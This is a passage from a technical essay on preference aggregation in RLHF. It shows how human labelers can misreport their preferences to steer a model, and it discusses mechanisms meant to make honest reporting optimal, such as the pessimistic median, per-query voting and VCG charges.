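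Careless labelers are a greater danger, because the formula treats a fast click as a sign of strong preference. If 5% of labelers always clicked on the longer answer within 0.05 units, they would add about 0.4 to the longer answer's estimated average advantage. The company would have to remove such labelers first, and measure response time from when a labeler finishes reading. Standard preference datasets don't include response times, but recording them takes very little effort.

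### Matching the method to the objective and the data

The table lists the options for a company that has already dealt with careless labelers. It includes Nash learning because that method needs only anonymous choices, but Nash learning optimizes for majority support. A company that wants to maximize average utility has to collect more than anonymous choices.

| Objective | Data needed | Method | Main condition or weakness |
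|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Labeler identities and overlapping labels | Dawid and Skene's procedure, or a precision for each labeler | Errors must be independent |
| The designers' judgment | A trusted set labeled by the designers | Weights learned from the trusted set | The set must cover the prompts that matter |
| Average utility | Many labels from each known group | Separate rewards, then averaged | Groups must choose with similar precision |
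| Average utility | Pairs of labels from the same person | First-order correction to DPO | Fails when preferences differ widely |
| Average utility | A label from every type on every comparison | Loss on unanimous comparisons | Discards most contested comparisons |
| Average utility | Anonymous choices with response times | Drift-diffusion estimate | Untested on model answers |
| Welfare of the worst-off group | Known or inferred groups, and a baseline for each | MaxMin-RLHF | Depends on the groups and baselines |
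| Each view in proportion to its support | Several labels per comparison | Pairwise calibrated rewards | Ignores intensity |
| Majority support | Anonymous choices | Nash learning | Ignores intensity |

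## Checking whether a labeler can gain by misreporting

Every method in that table relies on honest labels. Well-designed pay discourages guessing, but it doesn't deter a labeler who reads both answers closely and then gives a false label to steer the model toward what they prefer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues model labelers who may misreport their preferences. Each answer $y$ has a list of known features $\phi(y)$, and labeler $i$ has a list of weights $w_i$ for how much each feature matters to them. The labeler values an answer at the weighted sum $w_i \cdot \phi(y)$ and wants the trained policy $\pi$ to give answers with a high average value, $U_i(\pi)$. The model does not include pay. Honest labelers make Bradley-Terry choices using their true weights, while those who misreport choose false weights and use them instead.

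A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by doing this, whatever labels the others give:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\pi(D_i, D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[U_i(\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

Here $D_i$ is labeler $i$'s honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ is the labels generated from any false weights, and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's labels. The expectation is over the randomness in noisy choices. A weaker version, $\varepsilon$-strategyproofness, subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the right-hand side, so a labeler can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by misreporting. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the effort of working out a profitable lie, most labelers presumably won't try.

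The definition concerns the weights a labeler acts on, not individual flipped labels. Suppose a labeler values A above B by 1, and so picks A 73% of the time on average, but happens to pick it in only 67 of 100 comparisons. The fitted gap is then 0.71. Flipping six labels from B to A would bring the gap back to 1 and improve the model by the labeler's own values, but it would only correct for chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues wanted to distinguish such corrections from manipulation.

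If a proof of strategyproofness assumes that a lying labeler follows a single set of false weights, it might not cover a labeler who is honest on most prompts and lies on a few, because those answers may not fit any single set of weights. Impossibility results still hold without this assumption, because giving labelers more ways to lie can't make a method strategyproof.

### Two labelers and two answers

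In the simplest example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, two labelers judge responses on two features, which could be detail and warmth. Labeler 1 has weights (1, 0) and labeler 2 has weights (0, 1).

| Answer | Features | Value to labeler 1 | Value to labeler 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

The training method is Pessimistic Social Welfare (Zhong et al., 2024). It fits a separate reward to each labeler and picks the policy with the highest combined reward, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. With plenty of data, the caution no longer affects the result, and honest labels lead to A.

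Now labeler 1 reports (1, −1), as if they disliked warmth. Their reported value for A falls to 0, while B stays at 3/4. The reported averages are 1/4 for A and 3/8 for B, so the model gives B. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the average falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

The lie would be hard to spot in direct comparisons of A with B, where labeler 1 now picks B 68% of the time instead of the honest 56%. It works because labeler 1 subtracts labeler 2's weights from their own, so the two reports add up to (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0), which are labeler 1's true weights. For every pair of answers, the reward now reflects only labeler 1's tastes. Labeler 2 can retaliate by reporting (−1, 1). The reports then cancel, every answer gets the same reward, and training leaves the model at the reference policy.

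### The same incentive in a pooled reward

Most companies fit one pooled reward instead of a separate reward for each labeler. A pooled reward ranks answers by Borda score, and as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, voting theorists have long known that voters can gain by misreporting under the Borda rule. In the first example of misreporting above, one of three labelers buried an answer. With more labelers, misreporting can produce a result that is bad for everyone.

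This example uses ten labelers with the rankings and utilities from the earlier Borda example. Six rank the answers A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. Each labeler compares every pair once and always follows the ranking they report.

| Reports | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Top answer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 12 | 14 | 4 | B | 0.54 |
| Three of the six put B last | 12 | 11 | 7 | A | 0.60 |
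| All six put B last | 12 | 8 | 10 | A | 0.60 |
| All six put B last, and the four put C first | 12 | 4 | 14 | C | 0.20 |

In the second row, the lie raises average utility, so misreporting doesn't always harm the group. But once all six bury B, the other four can no longer get B. They prefer C to A, so they put C first, and C wins, although all ten people prefer B to C.

Labelers can also gain by exaggerating, even when a prompt has only two answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves this for a model that chooses between the same kinds of pairs it was trained on, with the probabilities implied by the fitted reward. Training at $\tau = 1$ from an even reference policy gives those probabilities. An honest labeler who values A above B by 1 picks A 73% of the time. If they pick A more often than that, the model also chooses A more often, and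 the more they exaggerate, the more they gain.

Under the formal definition, a labeler who picks their preferred answer every time is misreporting, even though none of the labels is false. In the Pell Grant example, this would cut the grant's share of choices from 41.5% to as little as 20%, the same effect as the greater choice precision described earlier. Exaggeration most helps the people with the weakest preferences, because low-income students already pick the grant almost every time and have no room to exaggerate.

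The same paper proves that labelers who already always pick the answer they prefer can gain nothing more by misreporting. Each vote moves the model toward one answer in that pair, so voting for the answer they like less can only hurt them. This doesn't contradict the table, because the model there gives a single answer out of three, and a vote between B and C helps decide whether A wins.

### How much harm one labeler can do

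MaxMin-RLHF trains for the worst-off group, so labelers can gain from a different lie, pretending to be badly off. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the two answers from their first example but give labeler 2 weights of (1/2, 1/2). A is now worth 1/2 to both labelers, while B is worth 3/4 to labeler 1 and 3/8 to labeler 2. With honest labels, MaxMin-RLHF picks A because its lowest value, 1/2, is higher than B's, 3/8. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), A appears to be worth 0 to labeler 1, and B wins. Labeler 1 gains 1/4 at the expense of labeler 2, who is actually the worse off of the two under B. If the model can mix its answers, the same misreport makes it give B 57% of the time, which still raises labeler 1's value from 0.5 to 0.64.

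The proof that one labeler can make a policy almost arbitrarily bad uses Pessimistic Social Welfare. In an example that fits its construction, ten labelers each value answer A at about 1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh labeler reports a weight of 10 on that feature, the most the method allows. This brings B's reported total to 9.9995, compared with 9.9990 for A, so B is chosen. The eleventh labeler gains 0.01, and average utility falls from 0.91 to 0.0009.

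This example depends on letting one person claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the company rescaled every labeler's weight vector to the same length, the eleventh labeler couldn't outweigh the other ten. But the method still wouldn't be strategyproof. In the two-labeler example, the false report would shrink to (0.71, −0.71), and B would still win by a reported total of 0.53 to 0.50. Rescaling also removes honest differences in how strongly people feel.

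### The price of ruling out manipulation

A company that insists on a strategyproof method may give up much of the average utility it could otherwise achieve. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for any such method with $k$ labelers, there are cases where it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited data.

Their proof builds on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. Under that theorem, if an election can have three or more possible winners, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is a dictatorship, which always follows one fixed voter. Allan Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance, showing that the strategyproof ones must be lotteries over dictatorships and "duples", rules that only ever choose between two fixed candidates.

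To apply this to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues give each answer its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. Any strategyproof training method is then also a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem limits which methods are possible.

Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, which they value at 1. They share a second choice, which they value at 0.99, and they value everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice gives an average utility of 0.99. A dictatorship picks one labeler's favorite, which gives an average of about 0.10, and a lottery over dictators does no better. A duple, which chooses between two fixed answers, can help only if the shared second choice is one of them. When there are very many possible answers, any lottery over duples must leave some answers with almost no chance, and the shared second choice could be one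 of those. As the value of the shared second choice approaches 1, the ratio of the lottery's average utility to that of the shared second choice approaches one tenth.

No better bound is possible if utilities are never negative, because the company could draw one labeler at random and give that person's favorite answer. Each labeler would have a $1/k$ chance of getting something they value at least as much as any compromise, so average utility would be at least $1/k$ of the best possible average.

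The bound may be too pessimistic in practice. It gets worse as the company adds labelers, but the example behind it also becomes less realistic, since hundreds of people would need hundreds of different favorites and one near-perfect compromise. *Algorithmic Impact* tested the random-labeler rule on four sets of real preferences, including choices between language model responses and decisions about who should receive a kidney, and reports smaller losses where people agreed more.

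The theorem also assumes that labelers could hold any ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues' pessimistic median avoids the bound by restricting the problem. RLHF also differs from elections in that the model and the answers labelers see can change during labeling, a point that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes to Dai and Fleisig. The proof for RLHF covers a fixed set of comparisons, and working with a fixed set is only part of what many developers do.

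### What a successful lie requires

A method is not strategyproof if a labeler could gain by lying in even one possible case. To judge whether an actual labeler poses a risk, a company should consider what that person would need to know to gain by lying and how much of the data they supply.

Labeler 1's false report worked because it exactly cancelled labeler 2's taste for warmth. Suppose labeler 1 had been wrong about that taste, and labeler 2 also cared only about detail. The reports would add up to (2, −1). Given a choice between answers with features (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), the model would pick the second, leaving labeler 1 with 0.5 instead of 0.6. To lie well, a labeler has to know roughly how the company combines labels and what the other labelers are reporting. According to a passage that Coyne quotes, InstructGPT's researchers used a shared chat room to answer labelers' questions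 about edge cases. A labeler could learn much there about what the researchers wanted, but not necessarily how the training would use each label.

A labeler's influence also depends on their share of the data. Suppose 40 labelers, about as many as InstructGPT had, supply equal numbers of labels on a question where A and B each win half the time. One labeler, who would honestly pick A 73% of the time, starts picking it every time. A's overall share rises by 0.7 percentage points, which moves the fitted gap by 0.027. With training at $\tau = 0.2$ from an even reference policy, the model then gives A 53% of the time instead of 50%. With 1,500 labelers, the effect would be negligible.

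But labels aren't always spread so evenly. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one labeler per prompt, so if one person labels most of the prompts on a rare subject, that person almost entirely determines the reward there. The method of combining preferences also matters. MaxMin-RLHF protects a tiny group as much as a large one, which gives the tiny group as much reason to misreport.

### Who has a reason to steer

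The labeler must also care how the trained model behaves, and paid labelers may never use it. A company can also drop labelers who disagree with it too often. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT included scoring the answers that applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. Such screening makes it harder for someone with an obvious agenda to be hired, although an applicant could give the expected answers until hired.

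There seems to be no public account of paid labelers deliberately steering a model through RLHF. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies publish little about individual labelers, and outsiders can't check for it in a dataset that doesn't record who gave each label.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people knew they were training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their decisions would train an AI they would face later, and 103 others were not told about any training. Those training the AI rejected more unfair offers, meaning offers that gave them $3 or less.

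A second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other participants. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group. So people will change their choices to shape a model even when they don't benefit.

However, turning down an unfair offer cost participants at most 15 cents, because their bonus was only 5% of their winnings from one random round. Also, only the people training an AI saw a webcam icon on the screen, and some of them may have behaved more fairly because they felt watched.

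*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, suggests that these people weren't calculating much. Participants could train an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. They rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned more immediately and taught the AI to accept such offers in future. They were training the AI to follow a norm of fairness, whereas the self-interested labeler in the theorems would train it for their own profit. Whether that counts as misreporting depends on what the labelers were asked. If a company asks how a model ought to behave, people may answer better by following their ideals than their habits.

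Users who rate their own assistant have more at stake, and nobody screens them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on labelers' incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. The best evidence on users comes from a music experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), in which 750 people listened to songs on a custom player. Those told that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. People who expected personal recommendations afterwards also behaved differently from people who didn't. In a survey at the end, nearly half said they changed their behavior on real platforms to influence their recommendations, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

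These listeners were mostly trying to help the system learn their own tastes, which does no harm if each person gets a separate model but can if the company pools the ratings. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal in the GPT-4o update described earlier. With pooled ratings, a thumbs-down that a user means as an instruction to their own assistant also influences everyone else's.

Organized groups are the most worrying case for a pooled reward, since they can supply enough labels to matter and can agree on what to report. Strategyproofness doesn't address them, because it only rules out gains by one labeler acting alone. A famous field case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from conversations. Treiman and colleagues recount that users set out to teach it racist, sexist and anti-Semitic language, and that it went offline within 16 hours. Tay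 shows that some people want to steer a chatbot, but it is little evidence of how well RLHF would resist them, because Tay learned from what people wrote to it and not from comparisons by hired labelers. Some people may also corrupt feedback purely to do damage, which researchers usually study as a problem of robustness to bad data, without considering the culprits' goals.

Paying clients have the clearest motive to misreport. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a proposed auction by Duetting and co-authors in which advertisers bid for influence over each successive piece of text a model writes. A hotel and an airline might both pay for a place in the same paragraph about Hawaii. Such clients know the rules and profit directly from the output, so the theory's assumptions fit them far better than they fit a contractor comparing summaries. Because these clients already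 pay the company, it can use payment rules to discourage false bids.

### Testing a method and a workforce

A company can simulate misreporting to test its own training method. It fits weights to each labeler's existing labels and treats them as that person's true preferences. It then replaces that person's labels with ones generated from false weights, retrains, and calculates whether the labeler would prefer the new model to the original. Repeating this with many false reports gives a rough measure of how much a labeler could gain by lying. The company should also test groups of labelers with similar views, since in the ten-person example one labeler lying alone would have achieved nothing.

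The largest gain the company finds is a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, because the search may miss the best lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the same difficulty as an unsolved problem for auctions designed by machine learning. The company also can't use the simulation to detect whether anyone is lying now, and if someone is, the simulation will start from the wrong preferences.

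Skewed labels don't prove steering either. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the less consistent labelers rated requests as less harmful, and nothing suggests that they were trying to change a model. The company can run a better test, modeled on the experiments above. It gives some comparisons to randomly chosen labelers, uses their labels only for evaluation, and tells them so. It gives the same comparisons to other labelers and tells them that their labels will train the model. If the second group leans further toward one side, the prospect of influence is affecting the labels.

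Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 independent labels in each group, and more if each person supplies many of them. The groups should consist of different people. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that participants who had changed their behavior while training an AI kept the change after hearing that their choices no longer trained anything. A labeler who moves from training work to an evaluation batch might do the same, and the comparison would then miss the effect.

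## Choosing a rule that makes honest reports pay

A test like this can show that labelers are steering the model, but it doesn't stop them. A company can also change how it combines their labels so that steering gains them little or nothing.

Suppose three labelers' choices imply that they value warmth in an answer at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. The average is 0.17, so a model trained on the average becomes warmer. If the third labeler chooses as though their value were −2, the average falls to −0.43 and the model becomes colder, as that labeler wanted. The median is 0.3 either way. A labeler who is already below the median can't lower it by reporting an even lower value, and reporting a value above 0.3 would raise it.

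### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates). As before, each answer has known features and each labeler has a weight for each feature. Let there be $d$ features and $k$ labelers, each with $n$ comparisons. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's choices.
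2. Draw a region around each fitted set, large enough that all $k$ regions contain the weights behind the labels with probability $1-\delta$.
3. Take one point from each region and find the median weight for each feature. Doing this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under whichever possible median is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

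The worst-case scoring stops the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data on it are thin.

The guarantee against lying depends on the assumption that the average features of the model's answers can take any combination of values within fixed limits, so that the possible values form a hyperrectangle. The model could then be as warm as possible whether its answers were detailed or brief. The best policy sets each feature separately, at its upper limit if the median weight is positive and at its lower limit if it is negative. A labeler who likes warmth therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the model is already as warm as possible, and if it is negative, a larger positive report won't change the median.

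This is how the method avoids the limit that strategyproof training may achieve only $1/k$ of the best average utility. The proof gives every answer its own feature, so the average features are the answers' probabilities. These must add up to 1, so the model can't raise one without lowering another.

Labelers can manipulate the median if features trade off. Suppose the model must choose between answer A, with one unit of detail, and answer B, with one unit of warmth.

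| Labeler | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |

When everyone reports honestly, the median weights are 0.6 for detail and 0.7 for warmth, so the model gives B. If labeler 1 instead reports a weight of 2 on detail, the median for detail rises to 0.9 and the model gives A. Language models often face trade-offs like this, such as the one between thoroughness and brevity.

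### How much a labeler can still gain

Even when the assumption holds, noisy labels leave a small reason to exaggerate. Suppose a labeler has a weight of 0.1 on warmth and makes 100 comparisons between answers that differ only by one unit of warmth. The fitted weight has a standard error of 0.2, so it is negative about 31% of the time. The labeler can prevent this by always picking the warmer answer. But someone with such a small weight has little to gain from doing so, and for someone with a weight of 1, the fitted weight almost never has the wrong sign.

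Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, labeler $i$ gains no more by misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Four times as many comparisons per labeler roughly halve the limit. The number $\kappa_i$ measures how well the labeler's comparisons cover everything the trained model might do. Suppose there are two features, each ranging from −1 to 1. If the answers in every comparison differ by one unit on both, with the directions varied independently, $\kappa_i$ is 1.4. If they differ in warmth in only one comparison out of 100, it is about 10, and the labeler needs 50 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The company controls this because it chooses the comparisons.

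The loss of average utility has a limit too:

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and the second comes from estimating the weights. The same limit holds if labelers exaggerate in the way that serves them best. The second term makes large groups expensive. If the company doubles the number of labelers, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep that term from growing, which is eight times as many labels in total. The constants also grow exponentially with the largest score an answer can have. Raising that score from 1 to 5 multiplies the error limit for the fitted weights by about 30.

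The first term has a more serious problem. It shrinks as labelers join only because the proof assumes that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their average. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. For the Pell Grant, the median weight is −1 and the average is 1.2, however many students take part, so the method would leave the grant out and the loss would never shrink. The limit on gains from lying doesn't depend on this assumption.

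### Voting on one query at a time

*Strategyproof* rules can also split the decision by question instead of by feature. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies a model that faces a stream of queries, each a choice between two answers. Let $x_z$ be the difference in features between the two answers to query $z$, and $p_z$ the probability that the model gives the first. The model's impact is

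$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,x_z\big]$$

If a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w_i$, then $w_i \cdot \psi$ is how much better off the labeler is with the model than with one that flips a coin on every query. Two models with the same impact $\psi$ are therefore equally good for every labeler, even if they answer particular queries differently.

In voting by query, the company uses each labeler's reported weights to work out which answer they prefer on each query, and counts that preference as one vote. The company can use any counting rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always wins. For example, it could follow the majority, require a two-thirds vote to depart from a default answer, or give each answer with probability equal to its share of the votes.

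Labelers do best by reporting honestly on every query, because each vote affects only its own query and can only help the answer it supports. Exaggerating a preference has no effect, since each labeler has one vote per query however strong the preference.

The paper also gives a condition that every strategyproof rule meets. Each labeler in effect faces a menu of possible models that depends only on the other labelers' reports, and the rule picks that labeler's favorite from it. The condition is hard to use for finding rules because a single model must be every labeler's favorite from their own menu.

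Random dictatorship, another strategyproof rule, draws one labeler at random and deploys that person's ideal model. The chance of drawing each labeler must be fixed before they report. Labelers get the same expected utility if the company instead draws a new labeler for each query and follows that person's preference, which amounts to voting on each query and answering in proportion to the votes. The company doesn't need a separate model for each labeler, because one model that answers with suitable probabilities can have the same impact, or come as close to it as the company likes.

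Gibbard's theorem doesn't limit the company to dictatorships and duples here, because utilities are linear and each query has only two answers. If a model had to pick one of several answers to the same prompt, a vote on one pair could determine whether a third answer was chosen, and the theorem's limit would apply again.

### Why pooled RLHF is sometimes strategyproof

A pooled reward already behaves much like random dictatorship. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels that favor the first answer to query $z$, and $\hat p_z$ the probability that the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives it. When the reward is linear in the features, the best fit satisfies

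$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\hat p_z\,x_z\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mu_z\,x_z\big]$$

This is the condition that produced the Borda ranking, written for features instead of separate answers. Subtracting half the average $x_z$ from both sides turns each side into an impact. A model that answers with the fitted probabilities therefore has the same impact as one that draws a random labeler for each query and copies that person's choice. This holds only if the queries after release have the same mix as those in training.

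If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, this is voting by query, so pooled RLHF is strategyproof for a model that only chooses within pairs. In the earlier example, six of the ten labelers could get A by ranking B last, because the model always gave the top-scoring answer. Those six value A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0. The table shows the average utility each of them receives under each use of the reward.

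| How the model uses the reward | The six are honest | The six rank B last |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses within each pair, with the fitted probabilities | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Always gives the answer with the highest score | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Ordinary RLHF trains the policy to get high scores, and it comes closer to the second row as the penalty weight $\tau$ shrinks. The result for pooled RLHF therefore gives little protection to a company that trains hard against its reward.

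When choices are noisy, labelers can still gain by exaggerating, even in the first row. If everyone exaggerates as far as possible, the outcome is random dictatorship. Labelers with strong preferences on every query already choose almost as if they were exaggerating fully, since with score gaps of 5 or more they pick their less preferred answer less than 1% of the time.

### What random dictatorship costs

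*Algorithmic Impact* proves that, for any fixed chances of drawing each labeler, random dictatorship's gain over a coin-flipping model can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain. The earlier guarantee that a random labeler's favorite achieves at least $1/k$ of the optimum doesn't apply here, because it assumes that utilities are never negative and gains over a coin flip can be negative. For the Pell Grant, always mentioning it beats a coin flip by 0.6 on average, but random dictatorship mentions it only 20% of the time, which is 0.36 worse than a coin flip.

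Real disagreements were less extreme. The researchers fitted weights on 15 features to the choices of 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset, and did the same with three other datasets. They calculated what share of the best possible gain random dictatorship would lose. The average split is how people divided, on average, between the more and less popular answer.

| Preferences about | Average split | Share of the possible gain lost |
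|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers (Community Alignment) | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 71 to 29 | 41.8% |

If every query split 80 to 20 and everyone had the same amount at stake, random dictatorship would lose 40% of the possible gain and majority voting would lose none. The actual loss on chatbot answers was smaller because people agreed more on the queries where the average preference was strong. Majority voting on each query might suit such data better, but the researchers did not report its loss.

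The 26% could be too high, because errors in the fitted weights make people look more different from one another than they are, which makes a rule that follows one person at a time look worse than it is. The weights were fitted to an average of about 57 comparisons per person and predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. Some labelers did worse under this rule than with a coin-flipping model, but this also happened under ordinary RLHF and under the policy with the highest average utility.

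The strategyproofness proofs take each labeler's weights as given. A company would have to estimate them from noisy labels, which brings back the small incentive to exaggerate that labelers have under the median method.

### Influence that follows accuracy

A company that trains in rounds can reward honesty with future influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study labelers who report a probability for each comparison, such as a 70% chance that A is better. The company takes a weighted average of the reports, trains the model, and then learns from customers' experience which answer was really preferred. It updates labeler $i$'s influence $v_i$ by

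$$v_i \;\leftarrow\; v_i\,\Big(1 - \alpha \cdot \text{average of }(\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2\Big)$$

where the outcome is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they preferred B, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty.

Under squared error, labelers minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. A labeler who believes that A has a 70% chance expects an error of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$ from reporting 70%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%. For five labelers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.12. With that value, if the labeler's beliefs are right, honest reports would leave them with about three times as much influence after 100 updates as always reporting 100%.

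Hao and Duan judge rules by regret, which is the total squared error of the combined report minus that of the most accurate single labeler. A plain average keeps weighting all labelers equally, however accurate each has been. If one of five labelers is always right and the others always report 50%, the average is off by 0.4 every time, and regret grows by 0.16 per round. Under Hao and Duan's rule, regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks toward zero. Regret is a narrow standard, though, because the average of many independent judgments can be more accurate than any one of them.

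Hao and Duan also find that the median fails, because their labelers want something different from those in the case for it above. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers care about what the model does. Under a median, such labelers can't bring the result closer to what they want by lying. In Hao and Duan's model, labelers want the company to use their own report. A median uses only the middle report, so everyone tries to guess where the middle will be. They all settle on the same number, which may not be anyone's real opinion.

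A labeler who cares about the model could defeat the accuracy rule by gaining influence through honest reports on questions they don't care about, then using it on one that matters to them. In the final round, labelers have no future influence to protect, so this incentive to report honestly disappears.

The scheme also needs data on what customers turn out to prefer, so that labelers' reports can be scored against it. Hao and Duan assume that a labeler's own preference is also their forecast of customers' preferences. A labeler who knows that most customers disagree with them would do better by reporting the customers' view. That is useful if the company wants evidence of what customers think, but it would discourage labelers in the minority from reporting their own views, which is a problem if the company promised to hear them. If customers' preferences are measured by thumbs ratings, the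 rule favors labelers who predict momentary approval, the signal that went wrong in the GPT-4o update.

In simulations with up to 100 labelers, regret per round fell toward zero under the new rule but not under the average or median. Preferences and outcomes were random numbers, so the simulations test the formula, not how people would respond to it.

### Charging clients for their influence

Under the rules discussed so far, reporting is free. If a company charges labelers or clients for their influence, it can give strong preferences more weight without encouraging everyone to claim them. Rawat discusses such charges alongside peer prediction, which instead pays people for informative reports. The charges make people cover the cost their reports impose on others.

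The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the amount the others lose because that participant takes part. Suppose three clinics share a chatbot that can give either detailed or brief answers. Detailed answers are worth \$10,000 more than brief ones to clinic 1, while brief answers are worth \$4,000 more to clinic 2 and \$3,000 more to clinic 3. The mechanism picks detailed answers because \$10,000 exceeds the combined \$7,000. Without clinic 1, the others would have had brief answers, so clinic 1 pays the \$7,000 they lose and has a net gain of \$3,000. Clinics 2 and 3 pay nothing because neither changes the result.

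Clinic 1 would still pay \$7,000 if it claimed a value of \$100,000, so exaggerating gains it nothing. If clinic 2 claimed \$8,000, brief answers would win by \$11,000 to \$10,000. Clinic 2 would then owe \$7,000 (the \$10,000 clinic 1 loses minus the \$3,000 clinic 3 gains) for a result worth only \$4,000 to it.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to groups that share the cost of fine-tuning one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. Without charges, a group that places some value on even its least favorite answer can always gain by reporting that answer as worth nothing.

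Training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, so the charge has to include it too. Let $S_{-i}(\pi)$ be the total value of policy $\pi$ to everyone except group $i$, minus the penalty. If $\pi$ is the policy trained on all the reports and $\pi_{-i}$ the one trained without group $i$, the group pays

$$S_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - S_{-i}(\pi)$$

Suppose the clinics' reference policy gives detailed answers 50% of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of \$5,000. Training without clinic 1 would produce a policy that gives detailed answers 20% of the time. The table shows what happens when clinic 1 takes part.

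| Value clinic 1 claims | Answers that are detailed | Benefit to clinic 1 | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$10,000 (honest) | 65% | \$4,480 | \$2,370 | \$2,110 |
| \$20,000 | 93% | \$7,330 | \$6,360 | \$970 |

Exaggeration still buys more influence, but the extra influence costs more than it is worth.

Sun and colleagues prove that under this charge, every group does best by reporting honestly, and an honest group is never worse off for taking part. With a KL penalty, any other charge that makes honesty best can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the reward models have small errors, a group can gain only a limited amount by misreporting its reward. For example, if every score is accurate to within 0.02, on a scale where a group's best answer scores 1, a group of ten can gain at most 0.4, compared with a total value of up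 to 10.

They tested the charge on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. A group could claim extra members or submit a reward that downplayed what the other group wanted. Both tricks produced a model that the dishonest group valued more, but after paying the charge, the group was worse off in every case than if it had reported honestly. To save computation, they chose the final model from a fixed set of mixtures instead of training a new one for each report.

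The main practical obstacle is the extra training. Calculating the charges for ten groups takes ten more training runs, each leaving out one group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those runs early, which keeps honesty optimal but can make some charges negative. Using saved checkpoints from the main run avoids the extra runs, but it weakens the guarantee that honesty is optimal, because a group's own report affects the checkpoints.

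VCG also requires the company to find the exact best option. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) rejects it for advertisers bidding to influence a chatbot's replies, because finding the optimal language model is intractable and even finding the single best reply is difficult. The company can avoid this problem by choosing the best of a fixed list of candidates, though the result can be no better than the best candidate listed. The proof still holds because it only needs an exact maximum over a list that doesn't depend on the reports. VCG can't be used with MaxMin-RLHF or Nash welfare, because neither objective is a sum of the groups' values.

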